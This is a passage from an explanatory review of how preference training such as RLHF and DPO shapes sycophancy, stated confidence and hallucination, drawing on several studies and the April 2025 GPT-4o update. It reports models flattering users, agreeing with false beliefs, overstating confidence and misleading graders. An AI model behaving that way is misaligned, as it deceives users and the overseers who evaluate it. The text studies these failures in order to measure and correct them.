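ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is 2 percentage points, the bound subtracts 0.22. A B of 0.405 then still guarantees a positive gap. With an average error of 5 points the bound subtracts 0.56 and guarantees nothing.

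The theory assumes that developers have unlimited comparisons, that the reward model can represent any pattern of scores, and that training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. In practice, comparisons are limited, one network has to serve all prompts, and developers stop training early, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts for a real model. The best-of-N formula depends less on these assumptions, because it holds for any reward model that doesn't give tied scores.

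### Testing the prediction on agreement with users

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set Sharma and colleagues assembled from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they are unsure. In others, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model generated 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

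Answers that agreed with the user had a higher mean reward than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user disputed the model's answer.

We can't tell from these figures alone whether sycophancy would rise overall. Suppose agreement starts at 20% on every prompt, and the reward favours agreement by 0.2 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.4 on the rest. Overall agreement falls to 17.5% at β = 1 but rises to 23% at β = 10, because agreement can fall by at most 20 points where the reward favours correction but can rise by up to 80 elsewhere. As optimisation gets stronger, the overall rate approaches 35%, the share of prompts on which the reward favours agreement.

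The instructions may also have made the agreeing answers sound more encouraging or less hedged, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't control for length. Some prompts contained no false belief. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the model's favourite colour. If the 30–40% includes such prompts, it doesn't measure only agreement with errors.

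They next divided the prompts by the sign of the measured gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. A pattern like this was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the result shows that a gap measured on answers written for the purpose can predict how selection affects another model's ordinary answers.

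A version of that second model tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF. This is weaker evidence because both were existing public models, and the PPO version may have been trained with a different reward.

### When the reward model exaggerates

In the idealised theory, the reward gap matches the annotators' bias, but a real reward model has to generalise from limited data and can rely on a surface feature more than the annotators did.

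Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, side effects of rewriting were less likely to explain a difference in score. They did this for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. They also scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

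The reward models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people on average slightly disliked what the reward models favoured. Some of the 39.4% disagreement comes from noise in the human labels. When people are evenly divided on a pair, the majority vote of three annotators is close to random, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with it about half the time.

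The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may well have chosen it for other reasons, such as a more complete explanation, but a reward model can't easily separate jargon from the qualities that accompany it. On the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

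Sycophancy was different because the reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so they weren't exaggerating the annotators' preference. That fits Shapira and colleagues' view that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves. But the prompts were opinions, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy, so the test measures a preference for flattery more than tolerance of false claims. Three commercial models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

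Stated confidence is more directly relevant to hallucination. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to answers from a reward-model benchmark. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, even for answers that the benchmark listed as the worse of a pair. Public comparison data rarely include such scores, so the reward models had probably generalised from something else, perhaps the aversion to hedging that Zhou and colleagues found.

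If the reward favours high confidence regardless of the answer, training should raise stated confidence. Leng and colleagues report that models gave mostly high confidence scores after RLHF, whereas earlier versions used more of the scale. They also write that standard PPO worsens calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, the calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons.

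On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 54.8% to 73.9% and cut the calibration error from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. This suggests that calibration improved because more answers were right, while the stated confidence became even less informative. An evaluator should therefore compare the confidence attached to right and wrong answers, as well as checking the overall calibration error.

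### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, according to a forum copy of its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025). In a later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

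Shapira and colleagues' theorem shows how this could happen even if neither signal changed. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. The primary reward is 0.4 higher for correction than for agreement, and the user-feedback reward is 0.6 higher for agreement. With weights of 80% and 20%, the combined reward is 0.2 higher for correction. With equal weights, it is 0.1 higher for agreement. If the model initially agrees 20% of the time, optimisation at β = 10 lowers that rate to 3% with the 80/20 weights and raises it to 40% with equal weights.

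Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings reward sycophancy more than independent annotators' ratings do, because people who hold a false belief tend to choose the answer that agrees with it. They haven't tested the conjecture, and one incident can't confirm it. A developer could test it cheaply by having other people judge a sample of the same conversations.

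OpenAI's explanation is also tentative. Willison (2025) quotes its early assessment that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model more sycophantic. Measuring how much the thumbs-up signal contributed would require training runs that leave out one change at a time.

The update had also passed OpenAI's checks. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, offline evaluations missed the problem, though some testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of good results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, so users' approval helped both to train the model and to justify its release.

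### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising on a given prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing and non-agreeing answers. In the warfarin example, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is 0.405 at every β. The penalty cancels the reward gap exactly, and the false answer stays at 20%. Among all models that don't increase agreement, the result is the closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced.

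They proved this but didn't test it. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The penalty only stops agreement from rising, so a model that starts at 20% stays there. It also doesn't change the preferences among agreeing answers. If annotators favour confident falsehoods over hesitant ones, training will still replace the hesitant ones with confident ones, even though agreement remains at 20%.

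To apply the penalty, developers must also know which prompts contain a false belief, because a penalty on all agreement would punish a model for confirming a patient's correct suspicion that ibuprofen can cause bleeding when taken with warfarin. If developers know that a belief is false, they could reward the right answer directly. The program that detects agreement can also make mistakes, and training may exploit them, for instance by teaching the model to endorse a belief in wording that the program misses.

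### Adding counterfactual comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data instead. They looked for comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They trained the reward model on these pairs, in which the answer with the feature always lost, and mixed in ordinary comparisons so that the training data didn't become too unusual.

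This reduced average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general reward-model benchmark barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the sycophancy result to overcorrection, since the reward models had already chosen the sycophantic version less often than people did. But if annotators like flattery too much, a reward model that moves away from their choices may be improving. Agreement with annotators can show that a reward model has stopped exaggerating their biases, but not that its choices have become better than theirs.

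The method could be applied to confident falsehoods by adding a firmly stated error to the rejected answer. However, any mistake in the original comparison would carry over to the new pairs. If annotators chose the false warfarin answer, every new pair built from that comparison would also reward the falsehood.

Leng and colleagues' repairs for stated confidence have the same weakness. One of them retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that annotators chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

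r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

r̂ is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward of an answer that scores one point above average and takes 0.8 from one that scores one point below. Neither method uses labels of what is true, so if the reward model scores the false warfarin answer above average, both will encourage the language model to state it with more confidence.

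Both repairs reduced the calibration error. For Llama3-8B answering common-sense questions directly, the error was 17.3 points with standard PPO, 12.1 with the retrained reward model and 4.6 with the adjusted reward, with accuracy nearly unchanged. However, the models' stated confidence hardly got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 58% of the time with standard PPO, 56% with the retrained reward model and 58% with the adjusted reward, where chance is 50%. The improvement in calibration came mostly from lower stated confidence overall.

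### Modelling each annotator's bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a method published in September 2026, modify direct preference optimisation to allow for biased annotators. The developer names an attribute that a program can read from an answer, such as length, and the method estimates how strongly each annotator favours it. The probability that annotator k prefers answer A to answer B becomes

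P = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k · (δ(A) − δ(B)))

where δ is 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is the annotator's bias. The rewards r are those implied by the language model, as in ordinary DPO.

The bias term changes how much each comparison counts in training. Suppose the model's implied rewards for two answers are equal and an annotator has a bias of 1 towards long answers. Ordinary DPO gives the comparison a weight of 0.5. BA-DPO reduces this to 0.27 if the annotator chose the long answer, since the bias partly explains that choice, and raises it to 0.73 if they chose the short one.

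Ferrara and colleagues also prove that comparisons identify annotators' biases only up to a common offset. Suppose two annotators judge pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and choose the confident one 60% and 80% of the time. These three explanations fit their choices equally well:

| Genuine value of a confident tone | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias | Predicted choices |
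|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 60% and 80% |
| 0.41 | 0 | 0.98 | 60% and 80% |
| 1.39 | −0.98 | 0 | 60% and 80% |

The second annotator favours confidence by 0.98 more than the first in every row. But we can't tell from the comparisons whether both annotators are biased towards confidence or confident answers really are better. More annotators or more comparisons wouldn't help, because adding an amount to the attribute's value and subtracting it from everyone's bias leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Even the differences between annotators can be estimated only if they are linked, directly or through other annotators, by shared comparisons between an answer with the attribute and one without.

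The developer therefore has to choose the offset. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as in the starting model, but the developer can set another target. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision. They suggest that a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could settle it. For claims of fact, reference labels could serve the same purpose.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO on a dataset with artificial biases. Every answer ended with a signature, and 60 simulated annotators favoured certain names. If two answers were otherwise equal, an annotator with the average bias would choose the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before preference training, 96% after ordinary DPO and about 55% after BA-DPO. Ordinary DPO therefore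 amplified a bias whose size was known in advance. Across two models and two name attributes, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift caused by ordinary DPO, while Group-DRO, which reweights groups of annotators, removed only 4–18%. Ferrara and colleagues argue that this is because reweighting addresses disagreement between groups, not a bias that the groups share.

The results were more modest on real comparisons from 227 annotators. Ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Removing all of it wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because longer answers are sometimes better. Estimating a separate bias for each annotator gave nearly the same tuned model as estimating one for the whole pool, so developers can use the method without annotator identities or a stored record of each person's biases.

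BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that the developer declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared one of the two name attributes, the bias on the other remained. Another method, R-DPO, penalises length but made a second attribute, Markdown formatting, worse. At its published strength, it shortened the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens and raised the share with Markdown formatting from 58% to 70%.

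This limits how much the method can reduce hallucination. A program can detect an answer's length, formatting or stock phrases expressing certainty, but it can't determine whether an unfamiliar claim is true. BA-DPO could remove a reward for sounding certain while leaving the reward for the false claim itself.

### Measuring the reward gap before training

A developer can check for a harmful reward gap before training. The starting model answers prompts that have reference labels, someone sorts the answers into true and false, and the reward model scores them. If false answers have the higher mean score, even weak optimisation will tend to make them more common. The developer should also compare the two groups' averages of e^(βr) at the intended β, because a few high-scoring false answers can make false answers more common even if their mean score is lower.

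One prompt gives little information about the gap in scores between false and true answers. If a model produces 64 answers and 20% are false, there are about 13 false answers to compare with 51 true ones. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.6, too wide to detect the gap of 0.405 from the warfarin example. Averaging over 100 such prompts with similar gaps reduces the margin to about 0.06.

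Instructing the model to write 64 true and 64 false answers, as Shapira and colleagues did for agreement, narrows the margin for a single prompt to about 0.35. But the instructions may change the answers' tone and length as well as their truth. A sensible compromise is to use ordinary answers for the main estimate and write matched pairs only for features that might explain that estimate, such as a false claim with and without a hedge. The developer should repeat the measurement after any correction and include features that the correction didn't target.

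## Comparing hallucination rates before and after tuning

Preference training sometimes raises a model's hallucination rate and sometimes lowers it. One experiment can show both, depending on what the evaluator counts and whether the baseline is the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model or a finished chat model about to be trained further. A summary that omits these details can misreport a rise as a fall.

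### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To isolate the effect of preference training, an evaluator needs two versions of one model, saved just before and just after that stage. Both should answer the same prompts, with the same sampling settings and access to sources. One grader should score both sets of answers in mixed order, without knowing which version produced each answer.

Graders who do not know which version of a model wrote an answer can still favour one version. In Hosking and colleagues' study, annotators marked fewer false statements in assertive answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers themselves found more in the assertive answers. If tuning only made a model more assertive, such graders could report that its hallucination rate had fallen.

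Length matters too. Suppose that tuning triples the length of a model's answers about medicines, while 4% of its claims are false both before and after. If errors occur independently, the results look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 5 | 15 |
| Share of claims that are false | 4% | 4% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 18% | 46% |
| False claims in 100 answers | 20 | 60 |
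| True claims in 100 answers | 480 | 1,440 |

After tuning, each claim the model makes is no more likely to be false, but a patient who reads a whole answer is much more likely to encounter a false claim.

The rate per claim can mislead in the other direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise scores based on average factual precision in *Self-Memory Alignment* because they mix accuracy with length. If one of an answer's five claims is false and the model adds ten obviously true ones, the share of false claims drops from 20% to about 7%, though the false claim is still there. Questions with one-line answers avoid the problem. For longer answers, the evaluator can give both versions of the model the same length limit and report the number of false claims as well as their share.

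Abstentions need the same treatment in both versions, and InstructGPT's results show how much depends on it.

### InstructGPT's two comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT on tasks with a supplied text, such as summarisation. InstructGPT had both instruction tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from RLHF.

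OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, reports a hallucination rate of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after instruction tuning and 17.2% after RLHF. Instruction tuning therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and RLHF undid part of it. The announcement's final figure is lower than the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the instruction-tuned model's rate. Some people say that RLHF halved InstructGPT's hallucinations and others that it doubled them, depending on whether they compare the final model with GPT-3 or with the instruction-tuned model.

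The contractors who supplied the comparisons also marked the hallucinations. This makes InstructGPT one of the few cases where human preferences certainly shaped the model, but it also means the contractors' habits could have affected the measurement. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model learned to hedge too much because they had told contractors to reward humility about what it knows. Hosking and colleagues' annotators marked cautious answers as misrepresenting the request more often than ordinary ones, although the researchers themselves found similar rates for both kinds of answer. Extra hedging could therefore account for some of the rise in marked hallucinations.

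Answer length is another possible explanation for the difference. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instruction-tuned model might have given very short or degenerate answers in a separate toxicity test. If its answers were also short on these tasks, it had fewer chances to invent something. If errors are independent and the rate per claim stays the same, answers with 2.3 times as many claims would produce the entire rise from 7.8% to 17.2%.

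On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, RLHF did much better. Ouyang and colleagues scored the answers twice, once for truth alone and once for being both true and informative. They also ran a version in which the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. These are the automatic scores for the largest models:

| Prompt and score | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | After RLHF |
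|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary prompt: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Told to abstain if unsure: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 61.0% |
| Told to abstain if unsure: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, RLHF reduced false answers and increased true and informative ones. With the instruction to abstain, it increased both, raising false answers from 14.8% to 39.0% and true and informative ones from 20.6% to 31.5%. The instruction-tuned model had avoided falsehoods mostly by giving uninformative answers, which made up 65% of its total. Whether RLHF appears to have helped or harmed the model under this instruction therefore depends on which of the two rates an evaluator uses.

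The first of these results reversed when Ouyang and colleagues left out the training term that rewards predicting ordinary pretraining text. Told to abstain if unsure, the model trained without this term gave false answers only 5.6% of the time, and 58.8% of its answers were true and informative.

Other language models assigned these TruthfulQA scores, which overstated the RLHF models' gains. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators in their acknowledgements for pointing this out. Human graders still found an improvement over GPT-3, except for the smallest InstructGPT model, which did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

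Some of InstructGPT's fabrications probably had little to do with annotators' preferences. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model credited unnamed experts with several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed such answers to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

### Human comparisons graded by an answer key

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested models without human graders. They trained three Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B on about 100,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They then gave the models TruthfulQA's 817 questions in multiple-choice form, with one correct answer among four or five options. They scored the models' choices against an answer key, so answer length did not affect the results.

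Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and two training methods, PPO and DPO. This is probably a relative fall, for instance from 40% to 30%, because Li and colleagues' 31% improvement on an ethics test is relative (the error rate fell from 56.8% to about 39%) and one of their captions calls the loss of truthfulness slight.

Most of the loss came during instruction tuning, before PPO or DPO began. At that stage, the models learned to imitate answers that people had chosen from texts written by a language model, so people influenced it only through those choices. The later stages, where optimisation pressure could amplify a bias in the comparisons, caused less of the loss.

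Tuning on conversations may also have made the models worse at multiple-choice questions without making them more likely to state falsehoods in conversation. An evaluator could check this by giving the models, before and after tuning, a multiple-choice test on material supplied in the prompt. A similar drop in scores would suggest that the format was the problem.

Li and colleagues expect the same trends in larger models, but InstructGPT's TruthfulQA results give some reason to doubt this. The two studies used different formats, and their labels also differed because OpenAI's contractors had detailed instructions that mentioned truthfulness.

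### Correcting the comparisons

Training a model on comparisons could raise hallucination because the comparisons favour false answers or because the training method itself does damage. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate these two causes.

The researchers started from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 pairs of answers with preferences from both people and models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as factual or not. The researchers also prompted a language model to insert two or three errors into correct answers, then balanced the mixture to get 45,000 pairs.

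Standard DPO used the pairs as labelled. In a second version, the researchers reversed every pair in which a false answer had beaten a true one. Their full method, F-DPO, also strengthens the training signal on pairs with a true winner and a false loser. The loss on a pair is

−log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh))

where m measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Δh is 1 if the chosen answer is true and the rejected one false, and 0 otherwise. The number β scales the comparison, and λ sets the extra margin by which the true answer must win. Chaduvula and colleagues used λ = 100.

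For example, when β = 0.1 and m has reached 20 for a pair, ordinary DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.12 out of a possible 1, so it has little further effect on training. Because of the margin, F-DPO still gives it a weight of more than 0.99.

The researchers tested seven models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5, which the researchers count as hallucinations.

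| Model | Before | Standard DPO | DPO with reversed pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not given | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not given | 11.6% |

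Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that it often makes models less factual, but the average across all seven rose only from 22.0% to 22.1%. If the test had 500 prompts, as the rounding of the rates suggests, a 2-point difference like Gemma 2 9B's could easily be due to chance. Of the five rises, only those for Qwen2-7B and Gemma 2 2B exceed their margins of error, both narrowly, while the fall for Qwen3-8B is much clearer.

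In the column for reversed pairs, all five models tested ended close to or below their starting rate, with the same algorithm and nearly the same data. The order of the pairs therefore probably caused much of the rise in models whose rate went up. F-DPO cut the average rate to 11.6%, although it still left Gemma 2 2B with a higher rate than no further training did.

This is weak evidence about human bias. Skywork mixes human and machine preferences, some of the false answers are synthetic, and the researchers chose the final mixture, so it doesn't show how often people prefer a falsehood. The developers of the "before" models had also already tuned them.

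GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to produce answers that this one judge scores highly. The judge's scores had a good correlation with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but that doesn't rule this out. The judge also marked down harmful content as if it were false. It gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied with a request to help break an agency's encryption, because the answer promoted illegal acts, and 9 to a reply that declined. A model that became more compliant would therefore seem to hallucinate more.

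The effect of tuning also depended on the prompts. On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 instructions, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, but mostly by less than a percentage point. For three models, the rate rose on one test and fell on the other. For example, Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 7.2% to 9.2% on the first test but fell from 2.3% to 1.3% on AlpacaEval.

Chaduvula and colleagues' multiple-choice results for Qwen2.5-14B agree with Li and colleagues' finding that imitation does the most damage. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 50.0% before tuning, 37.1% after tuning on demonstrations, and 47.2% after standard DPO alone. Demonstrations selected for factual correctness did little better, at 39.3%. Lin, Gao and colleagues also found in *FLAME* that more factual demonstrations don't necessarily produce a more factual model, as one would expect if the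 demonstrations contain facts the model lacks. When Chaduvula and colleagues applied standard DPO after the factual demonstrations, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.2%, even though DPO had lowered the original model's score.

### Preferring the model's own correct answers

Zhang and colleagues used DPO to improve factuality directly. They built about 181,000 short Chinese questions with reference answers from an online encyclopedia, then sampled several answers to each training question from the model itself. A second model checked the sampled answers against the reference answer, and each training pair consisted of a correct answer and an incorrect one.

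The method relies on models having learned more facts than they show in a single answer. Baichuan1, a Chinese model, got 48% of the test questions right with one answer at a low temperature, which makes sampling less random. With eight tries at a higher temperature, it got considerably more right at least once. Some of these extra successes must be lucky guesses, particularly on questions with few plausible answers, but many probably reflect facts that the model had learned but didn't reliably produce. Training the model to prefer the correct answer makes that answer more likely without teaching the model a new fact from an annotator.

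Zhang and colleagues report gains for Baichuan and Qwen models on all seven of their benchmarks, which covered factuality, helpfulness and general skills. On their own test, GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with people 96% of the time. No annotator chose between the training answers, so the study shows that preference training can reduce falsehoods when correctness decides every pair, which it doesn't in ordinary human comparisons.

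### Causes that don't involve annotators

GPT-3 invented information in 41.4% of closed-domain tasks before it was tuned on annotators' data. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors come from pretraining, because many facts follow no pattern that a model could use to infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An evaluator who measures only the finished model may wrongly attribute these errors to the last stage of training.

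Models also hallucinate because they lack information, whether or not they have been tuned. A model can't know the contents of a private document or a drug warning published after its training data ends. To separate this cause from tuning, an evaluator can test both versions with and without the relevant source. Suppose that without the source, the hallucination rate is 30% before tuning and 36% after, and that with the source, the rates are 5% and 11%. Supplying the source lowers both rates by 25 points, and the remaining 6-point difference comes from tuning. In InstructGPT's closed tasks, the prompt already contained the source, so missing information can't explain the rise after RLHF.

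Reinforcement learning can also encourage guessing without any human labels. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with a program checking the answers. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a reward r that the researchers varied. A model that has probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) from answering, so answering pays only if

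p > (1 + r) / 2

The results for Qwen3-4B largely follow this rule:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The questions had four options, so a blind guess was right 25% of the time. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model could never expect a higher reward from abstaining than from guessing, and it stopped abstaining. Its rate of wrong answers rose by 12 percentage points. With about 100 test questions, that rise could be due to chance, but the difference between 39.3% and 10.3% at the two ends of the scale could not.

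The reward of 0.3 was too high for the other model, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, which had answered only about 45% of the questions correctly. The model learned to answer "I don't know" every time.

Checked rewards can also reduce errors by making the model more capable. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on mathematics problems with a reward of −0.25. The model never abstained, but its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34% because it solved more problems.

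### Calibration

A model's confidence can become less informative while its accuracy improves. The usual measure sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers before tuning. It gives 50 with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives the other 50 with 50% confidence and gets 25 right. Its accuracy is 70% and its calibration error is zero. After tuning, it gives all 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets 75 right. Its accuracy rises by 5 points, but its calibration error rises to 20 points.

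Whether tuning reduced this model's hallucinations depends on the definition of hallucination. Total errors fell from 30 to 25, but errors stated with at least 90% confidence rose from 5 to 25. If only confident errors count, as Yona and colleagues propose, the model produced five times as many hallucinations after tuning.

In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI showed that the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and that the match was much worse after post-training. The comparison covered all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from training on human preferences.

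Kalai and colleagues (2025) explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. A model that predicts text can reduce its training loss by correcting any mismatch between its probabilities and the actual frequencies, but RLHF doesn't include this incentive. The exact solution to the RLHF objective shows how calibration can be lost. Suppose a model correctly gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. If annotators' choices give the more likely answer a reward 0.405 higher than the other, optimisation at a strength of 5 raises its probability to 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

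The model assigns these probabilities internally. Users usually see only the confidence it expresses in words, which Leng and colleagues measured and which can change separately. Evaluators should therefore measure both kinds of confidence before and after tuning.

Jha and colleagues' experiment suggests that a tuned model can still detect, to some extent, when it is likely to be wrong. With no option to abstain, Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% of the medical questions correctly. After training with a reward of 0.3, it answered about 58% of them and was right on 82% of those. If its answers were otherwise unchanged, it would have got only about 47% of the skipped questions right. A model with no information about its own errors would have skipped easy and hard questions at the same rate. The experiment tests only when the model abstains, so it can't show whether the model's stated confidence would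 match its accuracy.

GPT-4's result may not hold for a 2026 model, because developers now combine human comparisons with model feedback and checked answers. Jha and colleagues' table shows how much one setting in such a reward can change how often a model guesses.

### When preference training raises or lowers the rate

| Study | Source of the preferences | Grader | Change after preference training |
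|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, supplied text | About 40 contractors | The same contractors | Hallucination up |
| Ouyang and colleagues, TruthfulQA | About 40 contractors | Trained models and people | False answers down with an ordinary prompt, up in one version when told to abstain |
| Li and colleagues | People | Answer key | Accuracy down, mostly from the earlier instruction tuning |
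| Chaduvula and colleagues | People and models, with synthetic errors | GPT-4o-mini | Up in five models, down in two |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reference answers | GPT-4 on their own test | Factuality up |

Preference training lowers the hallucination rate most reliably when the preferred answers are chosen for correctness, as in Zhang and colleagues' pairs and F-DPO. Training on ordinary preferences can also help if the starting model's answers are poor compared with those in the training data. The two models that improved under standard DPO started with hallucination rates above 40%, and the five that got worse started below 26%. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and part of the pattern may be chance.

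Preference tuning is more likely to raise the hallucination rate when annotators often preferred false answers to true ones, or when the starting model makes few errors because it says little. If an instruction-tuned model often abstains or writes two cautious sentences, almost any training for helpfulness will raise its low rate. In that case the evaluator should find out how many more true answers the tuned model gives, as well as how many more false ones.

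Only the first three rows concern preferences that came entirely from people. In the third, most of the loss came before the comparisons were used as comparisons, so InstructGPT's rise from 7.8% to 17.2% is the most direct evidence that annotators' choices can increase hallucination. This result covers one model family from 2022 and a kind of task that made up roughly 9% of the prompts in the comparison data. To attribute a rise in a newer model to its annotators, a developer would have to train two copies from the same checkpoint, one on the comparisons as labelled and the other on the same comparisons with the preference reversed wherever reference labels show it to be wrong. The developer would then have to compare the two copies separately on questions with a source, common misconceptions and obscure facts.

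## Estimating a tuned model's error rate from annotators' verdicts

Suppose annotators mark 36% of a model's answers as wrong before RLHF and 26% afterwards. Either the model has improved or the annotators now miss more of its errors, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separated these explanations by asking people to judge answers that already had reference labels.

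### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

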